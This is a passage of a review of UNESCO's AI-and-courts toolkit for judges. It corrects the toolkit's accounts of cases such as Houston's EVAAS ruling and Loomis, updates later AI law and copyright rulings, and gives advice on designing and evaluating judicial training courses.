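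The toolkit's most consequential legal error concerns Houston's school district, which used EVAAS, a secret algorithm owned by the company SAS, to help decide which teachers received bonuses or lost their jobs. The toolkit says on page 41 that a federal judge concluded in 2017 that this had violated the teachers' constitutional rights, but the judge made no such finding.

In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the judge described a tension between the company's secrecy and the teachers' right to due process. Courthouse News reports that he refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural due process claims, so they could go to trial. In a passage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he noted that data-entry mistakes or coding errors could make a score wrong.

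The parties then settled. According to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017), the district agreed to stop using the system and pay $237,000 in legal fees. The teachers' union AFT describes a narrower promise, to restrict the use of such scores. A judge can cite the opinion for the argument that people need enough information to find an error, but not as a final ruling that secret scoring is unconstitutional.

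In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing although the company had refused to reveal its method. Judges could not use the score to decide whether someone went to prison or for how long, and they had to give separate reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the score had to carry a five-part warning. These limits are weaker than they look because the warning alerts the judge that the score may be wrong but gives the defendant no way to show that it is.

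**Chubbs and Pickett.** Courts have disagreed about access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that matches DNA samples. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeal court let the developer withhold it as a trade secret. Stankovich and colleagues write that the defendant had no right to the code "prima facie". More precisely, Chubbs first had to show that the code was relevant and necessary to his defence, and he had not done so.

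In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave the defence access under a protective order, which limits who may see the code and how they may use it. This is usually the better solution, because the defence can examine the code while the company's competitors cannot. The defence needs access because such programs can contain errors. The toolkit reports that programming faults in STRmix, a rival DNA program, may have affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia.

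European law gives people further grounds for a challenge. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. Stankovich and colleagues say on page 110 that the European Court of Justice does not let companies use trade secrets to avoid disclosure, but they name no case. Judges can now cite *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

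France has a stricter rule for public bodies. Its Constitutional Council held in 2018 that a public body can't base a decision solely on an algorithm if it can't explain how the algorithm works without revealing protected secrets.

### Which right is at stake?

Discrimination cases often depend on proxies. Besides postal codes, Stankovich and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group about genetic testing for cancer. The insurer never asks for a test result but can guess at one from the membership. Similarly, requiring twenty years' experience excludes most people under forty.

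The toolkit says that a system using typical proxies for race "will" produce racially biased results. A court should have this claim tested. An expert can compare outcomes across groups, remove the suspected proxy and see whether the gap shrinks. That test requires data on race or health, which the developer may have avoided collecting, so the judge may have to allow its use under strict limits. The judge must also check whether national law requires intent to discriminate or only an unequal effect.

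A tool can also work poorly for a minority because nobody has tested it on them. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner challenged psychological and risk-assessment tools that the prison service had not validated for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached its statutory duty to take reasonable steps to keep its information accurate, but rejected his constitutional claims. The tools were not AI, but courts can also ask whether an AI system was tested on people like the person in the case.

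Module 4 and the bias chapter of Module 3 contain several other cases that a judge may want to use:

| Case | What happened | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI, Netherlands, 2020 | A court stopped a welfare-fraud system that combined personal data and ran mostly in low-income areas | Fighting fraud doesn't justify a disproportionate intrusion on private life |
| Deliveroo, Italy | A court awarded €50,000 because a rating system penalised riders for missed shifts whatever the reason | Treating everyone alike can still discriminate |
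| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | The data protection authority fined a delivery company €2.6 million over its rating of riders | Data protection law also covers management by algorithm |
| Robodebt, Australia, 2021 | The government settled for A$112 million after wrongly claiming welfare debts | People should not have to disprove a crude calculation |
| Clearview AI, US, 2022 | A settlement barred the company from giving private organisations access to its face database | A settlement binds the parties but sets no precedent |
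| *Gonzalez v. Google*, US, 2023 | The Supreme Court declined to decide whether platforms are immune from claims over recommended content | The case supports neither side on that point |

The toolkit's summary of *Nubian Rights Forum* merges two Kenyan High Court cases. Stankovich and colleagues write that in 2021 the court declared the national digital identity system unconstitutional because it lacked a legal framework and a data protection assessment. In *Nubian Rights Forum*, decided in 2020, the court allowed the system to continue if the government adopted proper rules. The 2021 ruling on the missing assessment came in a separate case brought by the Katiba Institute.

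The toolkit also reports that an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom an algorithm had dismissed. The court ruled by default, without hearing Uber's defence, so the judgment is poor authority on what counts as a fully automated decision.

The toolkit explains international law's three-part test for restrictions on freedom of expression, which must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Automated moderation can easily remove too much content. When YouTube replaced many human reviewers with AI during the coronavirus pandemic, the rate of mistaken removals tripled. However, the test binds states, so if a platform removes a post under its own rules, the judge must first ask whether national law places any duty on the company.

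### Who is liable?

The toolkit poses good questions about liability on pages 50 and 51 but doesn't answer them. Harm may result from the developer's design, a supplier's data or the way an organisation used the system. If the system has learned since its release, the developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

A judge can often start with the organisation that used the system. In the Robodebt, Deliveroo and Foodinho cases, that organisation had made or adopted the decision, and it paid. The claimant didn't have to prove which line of code was at fault. An organisation that pays may then try to recover the money from its supplier.

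Claims against developers are harder because the claimant may have to prove both a defect and its link to the harm. Stankovich and colleagues refer to a proposed EU directive on AI liability that would have eased this burden, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) fills part of the gap by treating software as a product and letting courts order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers harms such as injury and property damage. Someone who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a wrong score will need another legal basis for a claim.

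### Invented citations

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in a New York federal court filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them. The toolkit doesn't mention this outcome.

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas responded with a certification order, which Stankovich and colleagues quote at length. It required everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of a filing, or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. He would strike filings from anyone who did not submit the certificate.

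The order is a useful reminder but adds little legal responsibility, since US lawyers already answer for what they sign. A court still needs someone to open each cited case and confirm that it exists and supports the point. Confirming that it supports the point takes longer, because a real case with a wrong summary, such as the toolkit's account of the Houston ruling, looks convincing.

### Laws and lawsuits since 2023

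Module 4 distinguishes two approaches to governing AI. A *risk-based* approach sorts systems by the harm they might cause and places stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. A *human rights-based* approach starts from each person's rights and provides a remedy when they are violated. Stankovich and colleagues point out that human rights law already has courts and institutions to support it, and exists even in countries without a data protection law. Its weakness is that claimants need standing in a particular jurisdiction, which is difficult to establish when a system operates across borders.

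A judge will often need both risk-based rules and human rights law. Risk-based rules can require a company to keep records that a claimant later uses as evidence. Human rights law still applies when a system falls outside the definition of AI, as a simple formula like the one used in Robodebt might.

The main example of the risk-based approach is the EU's AI Act, which was a draft when the toolkit appeared and became law in 2024. The Act bans some practices, including the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Many systems that help courts research and interpret facts and law are classified as high-risk. The Act's provisions take effect in stages, so a judge must check which ones applied on the date of the events.

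The toolkit says that a Canadian code of practice on generative AI will become law as part of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

The toolkit's copyright exercise, on pages 70 and 71, also needs new material. It describes lawsuits by programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, by artists against Stability AI and Midjourney, and by Getty Images against Stability AI. In the artists' case, a US judge allowed the main infringement claims to proceed in 2024. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that the image model was not an infringing copy. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, so the court did not decide whether the training was lawful.

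The toolkit calls the US fair use defence largely untested for generative AI, but judges have since ruled on it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training a language model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), another judge ruled for the company, largely because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books. A third judge rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), where a company had used a competitor's legal summaries to build a rival research tool. These are first-instance rulings on different facts, so participants can still argue either side of the exercise.

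## Running a training course with the toolkit

A trainer at a judicial academy can teach from the toolkit without UNESCO's permission. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone translate and adapt the text, provided they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. Most of the preparation is cutting the material to fit the time available and fixing some of the exercises.

### Aims, formats and length

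Stankovich and colleagues recommend that any course aim to develop participants' knowledge, skills and attitudes. Knowledge means the human rights standards that apply to AI, including those a judge needs to decide a case. Skills means being able to apply those standards, for instance by assessing a system's risks before anyone deploys it. Attitudes concern the will to protect human rights in everyday work. Participants can begin practising skills during a course but may need follow-up. Attitudes are the hardest to assess because participants can usually guess which answers the trainer wants.

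The chapter "How to Use This Toolkit?" (pp. 197–198) describes four formats:

- an in-person workshop on all four modules, lasting at least three days, or four if participants are new to international human rights law
- a shorter workshop on selected modules, with any background needed from the others
- an online course followed by an in-person workshop
- self-study, alone or with colleagues.

The third format suits most academies, since participants can learn the terms at home and spend their time together on cases.

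The chapter also includes a questionnaire for trainers to send out before the course. Participants describe their experience of law, AI and human rights, choose the modules most useful to them and state their objectives. Trainers should also ask which AI tools participants already use at work and which systems their court has bought.

### The three-day agenda

Annex III contains a course template with nine sessions and about fourteen and a half hours of teaching. Day one covers how AI works and how courts use it. Day two covers transparency, case law and the Ethical Impact Assessment, and day three is mainly about human rights. Participation counts for 30% of the grade and six-question self-assessment quizzes for 70%. The template contains no quiz questions or pass mark, so the academy has to write the questions and set the pass mark.

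The timetable is too full. Session 5 lists ten cases for 90 minutes and also covers liability and evidence, which leaves less than nine minutes per case. Three cases would be enough, preferably including one from the participants' own region. AI-generated evidence comes up again only in the last session, alongside cybersecurity, intellectual property and virtual reality. It should have its own session on day two, because judges can't choose whether parties bring them such evidence.

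Participants must read the toolkit before the course, but few working judges will. Pages 25 to 45, which cover machine learning, data, black boxes and human oversight, are a more realistic assignment.

### Three activities to run

In the **hiring trial** (p. 35, 90 minutes), the plaintiffs accuse a technology company of using a biased hiring algorithm. They submit an AI-generated audit report and an AI-generated simulation of the company's hiring process that uses historical data. An expert then uses AI to search the company's internal messages and finds employees worrying about bias.

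In the toolkit, the defence calls this expert, although the messages suggest the company knew about the problem. The trainer should make the expert a witness for the plaintiffs and give the company a different expert, who criticises the audit. The handout should also omit the closing list of legal implications, which gives away the issues participants are supposed to find.

Participants form three groups representing the plaintiffs, the company and the judges. They read for 15 minutes and prepare for 25. Each side then has five minutes on each of the three pieces of evidence, and the judges use the last 20 minutes to rule on each piece under national law and explain their reasons.

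The scenario needs more facts, so the trainer could add that the simulation does not use the company's real code, and that the search tool flagged 200 messages, of which a person has read 30. The judges should see that the simulation proves little unless someone shows that it behaves like the real algorithm. The messages are different because people wrote them and the judges can read them. The search tool only found them, though it may have missed others that help the company.

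***Smith v. AI Financial Services* (pp. 125–126, 60 minutes).** John Smith, an African American, claims that a lender's automated system refused him a mortgage because of racial bias. The lender replies that the system uses only financial criteria. Each side has an expert, and participants decide the case under their own law.

The toolkit gives the outcome, a win for Smith, which the trainer should hold back until the end. It also mentions a gap in approval rates but gives no numbers, so the trainer can supply them in two stages. On the first sheet, the lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. After participants make a provisional ruling, they receive a second sheet, on which the rates for applicants with similar incomes and debts are 68% and 64%. They then discuss whether the second comparison is the right one, since past discrimination may have affected incomes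 and debts too.

In one 45-minute exercise (p. 189), an employment agency wants software to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work and sort people into high, medium and low groups. The software uses age, gender, health, caring duties and other factors. Participants rate the system on the four-level scale in Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The scale runs from level I, where a decision has little or no impact and its effects are usually brief and reversible, to level IV, where the impact is very high and often irreversible.

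Participants should write down a level before they talk, so that they don't just follow the most senior judge. The scenario doesn't say what happens to people in the low group, so halfway through, the trainer can announce that those people will lose access to training courses. Many participants will probably then choose a higher level, even though the software has not changed.

The toolkit's scenario on judges who use generative AI (pp. 83–85) works less well, because it already lists the problems and leaves participants little to decide. A better exercise gives them a one-page chatbot memo with six citations, two of them invented and one real but wrongly summarised, and has them check all six in a legal database.

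### A one-day programme

An academy with only one day could use this plan:

| Time | Session | Material |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Short written test on an unfamiliar case | Trainer's own |
| 9:30 | How AI systems learn and go wrong | Module 1, pp. 25–45 |
| 11:00 | The hiring trial | p. 35, with the changes above |
| 12:30 | Lunch | |
| 13:30 | The job-seeker score | p. 189 |
| 14:30 | Checking a chatbot's citations | Trainer's own |
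| 15:30 | Second test, and one change each participant will make at work | Trainer's own |
| 16:15 | Close | |

This plan leaves out the country case studies, facial recognition, deepfakes, copyright, cybersecurity and most of the rights in Module 4. It also leaves out the Ethical Impact Assessment, which is a serious loss for anyone who helps a court choose software. If the group includes court presidents or administrators, the assessment should replace the hiring trial. Participants need to know the basics of human rights law before they arrive, because there is no time to teach those basics during the day.

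### Where institutions have used it

Stankovich and colleagues don't say where the pilot workshops took place, who attended or what changed in the text as a result.

The best-documented course took place in Doha from 8 to 11 December 2024. UNESCO organised it with the Center for Legal and Judicial Studies at Qatar's Ministry of Justice and the country's National Commission for Education, Culture and Science. According to UNESCO's account, reposted in Practice Source's *Judicial Professionals from the Arab Region Trained on Artificial Intelligence*, the course was based on the toolkit and trained 34 judges and prosecutors from ten countries, including Algeria and Yemen. Participants studied AI adoption, algorithmic decision-making, case law and regulation.

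UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) organised a course in Bangkok with the Thailand Institute of Justice from 12 to 14 November 2025. According to UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 27 judges from 13 Asia-Pacific countries took part. UNDP doesn't mention the toolkit, but Digital Watch's *Judges in Asia join UNESCO-led training on ethical AI in justice* (2025) describes the course as based on it. Digital Watch puts the number of countries at 11, but its article presents the event as still to come or just beginning, so UNDP's later count is probably more reliable.

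The Bangkok trainers included Leah Verghese of DAKSH, an Indian judicial reform think tank, and the Thai law professor Peerapat Chokesuwattanaskul. He asked why a pattern that reflects reality should be called bias, a question that would work well in any course. He answered that an accurate correlation can still reinforce discrimination.

Other events have a weaker connection with the toolkit. Digital Watch's *UNESCO and African network advance AI in justice* describes a workshop in Maputo for 31 members of the African Network of Judicial Trainers. It names the 2025 Guidelines and *AI Essentials for Judges* as the materials, which participants agreed to adapt for their national curricula. The European Judicial Training Network (EJTN) has shared the toolkit with its members, according to its *UNESCO hosts a key webinar on AI in the Courts* (2024), though this doesn't show that anyone taught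 from it. More than 1,200 people joined the webinar on 21 November 2024, but EJTN doesn't describe it as toolkit training.

### Two online courses

Trainers who want to combine online and classroom teaching can choose between two free UNESCO courses. The 2022 course has six modules: digital change in justice systems, AI adoption, online courts, algorithmic bias, human rights, and ethics and governance. The module on online courts compares British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal with smart courts in China. The European Commission's *UNESCO Massive Open Online Course* lists video lectures, transcripts, slides and short assessments among the course materials.

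The 2026 course *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, which UNESCO developed with the University of Oxford, draws on the toolkit but is more practical. According to eucrim, it includes case studies, exercises and scenario-based discussions on questions such as how to evaluate AI output in court and avoid relying on it too much. eucrim puts the length at about 18 hours, while UNESCO's announcement, reposted in SUFE's *UNESCO and University of Oxford launch a free global course on AI* (2026), gives about 12 guided hours plus optional resources. The optional resources may explain the difference.

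The course also introduces an AI and Rule of Law Checklist. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO and Oxford University launch global AI course for courts*, the checklist should help courts examine AI systems and their outputs, including outputs that parties submit as evidence. This could fill a gap, because the toolkit's data checklist covers a system's inputs more than its outputs. Trainers should try the new checklist on the hiring trial before adopting it.

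An academy's choice of course may depend on language. The 2026 course opened in English on 27 April, with French and Spanish versions planned for June. The 2022 course is also available in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Russian, but it predates ChatGPT, so an academy that uses it will have to add material on chatbots.

### The Council of Europe's alternative

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, adopted its own curriculum in June 2026. The *Model Technology Curriculum for Judges* (2026) has four programmes: basic digital skills, data and system security, advanced knowledge of AI, and leadership for heads of courts. The toolkit's template focuses on AI from the first session, whereas CEPEJ's curriculum introduces AI in the basic programme and covers security before advanced AI.

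CEPEJ's plan sets out a training path for a judge's whole career, while the toolkit supplies explanations, cases and exercises for one course. An academy could use the plan to decide who needs which training and take some of the content from the toolkit.

CEPEJ's guidance on teaching methods is stronger than the toolkit's. It recommends that judges try real software in a controlled setting and respond to simulated incidents, such as a manipulated document or a biased AI answer. Most of the toolkit's activities are discussions, although one uses an online demonstration of how risk scores work. CEPEJ also recommends that trainers ideally be judges with experience of new technology, working alongside computer scientists who understand courts. For trainers, the template in the toolkit's Annex III has only a blank table for names and contact details.

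### What the participation figures count

The toolkit's opening summary cites 35,000 judicial actors from over 160 countries, but this figure does not count users of the toolkit. The foreword gives the more exact figure of 34,800 and links it to the original subjects of the Judges' Initiative, which did not include AI. Digital Watch's later figure of 36,000 also covers the whole Judges' Initiative. By contrast, the Doha and Bangkok courses trained 61 people in total.

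UNESCO's survey on AI use, run between September 2023 and April 2024, needs similar care. It received answers from more than 500 judicial operators in 96 countries, an average of about five per country, which is far too few to describe any one judiciary.

*Draft UNESCO Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts* (Gutiérrez, 2024), the consultation draft of the 2025 Guidelines, states the results in UNESCO's own wording: 44% of respondents were already using AI tools such as ChatGPT for work-related activities. DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) misreports this as 44% actively using ChatGPT. Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* reports that 41% had used a language model. Neither figure shows how often people used the tools, so someone who tried a chatbot once may count the same as a daily user.

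Nine percent of respondents reported that their organisations had issued guidelines or provided AI-related training. Some accounts wrongly suggest that this is the share of judges with training. The figure could include a judge whose court circulated a short memo, and might leave out one who took UNESCO's online course independently. It is good evidence that few courts support their staff on AI, but it doesn't measure how much judges know about it.

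Sabra also reports that 55% used AI output after reviewing and editing it, while 6% used it without checking. The 55% is presumably a share of AI users, since only 44% of all respondents had used AI for work. The citation exercise can give a trainer better information than these self-reports.

### Does the training work?

There appears to be no published before-and-after test, follow-up study or independent evaluation of training with the toolkit. The accounts of the Doha and Bangkok events cover attendance, topics and speeches. UNDP adds that participants ended with a "shared understanding" that AI needs strong governance, but many may already have held that view.

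The toolkit's template sets aside half an hour a day for feedback and assessment but includes no test at the start, so a high quiz score could reflect what a judge already knew. Stankovich and colleagues set a more demanding standard in a footnote, which says an evaluation should consider changes in individuals, their organisations and wider society that can plausibly be attributed to the training.

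A useful evaluation would test judges on a realistic case before the course. Each judge would receive a short file containing several AI outputs, some sound and some faulty, and decide which to accept and what further information to order. They would do the same with a different file at the end of the course and again six months later. Half the group should start with each file, in case one is easier, and the markers should not know when a judge wrote an answer.

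Without the sound outputs, a course that taught judges to distrust everything would get a perfect score, even though rejecting reliable evidence is also a mistake.

The academy should also find out what judges do differently at work. After six months, it could ask whether they have ordered disclosure about an AI system, recorded their own use of a chatbot or helped their court write rules. It should check their answers against documents where possible. It should not grade the outcomes of their rulings, because that would threaten judicial independence.

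The academy needs a comparison group to separate the effect of the course from whatever else judges learn about AI in those months. If more judges apply than it can take, it can draw lots for places and test the judges on the waiting list at the same times as the participants. A single course with 34 participants will reveal only large effects, so academies should use the same test and combine their results. They should also report how many participants dropped out, because those who return for the last test are likely to be the most interested.
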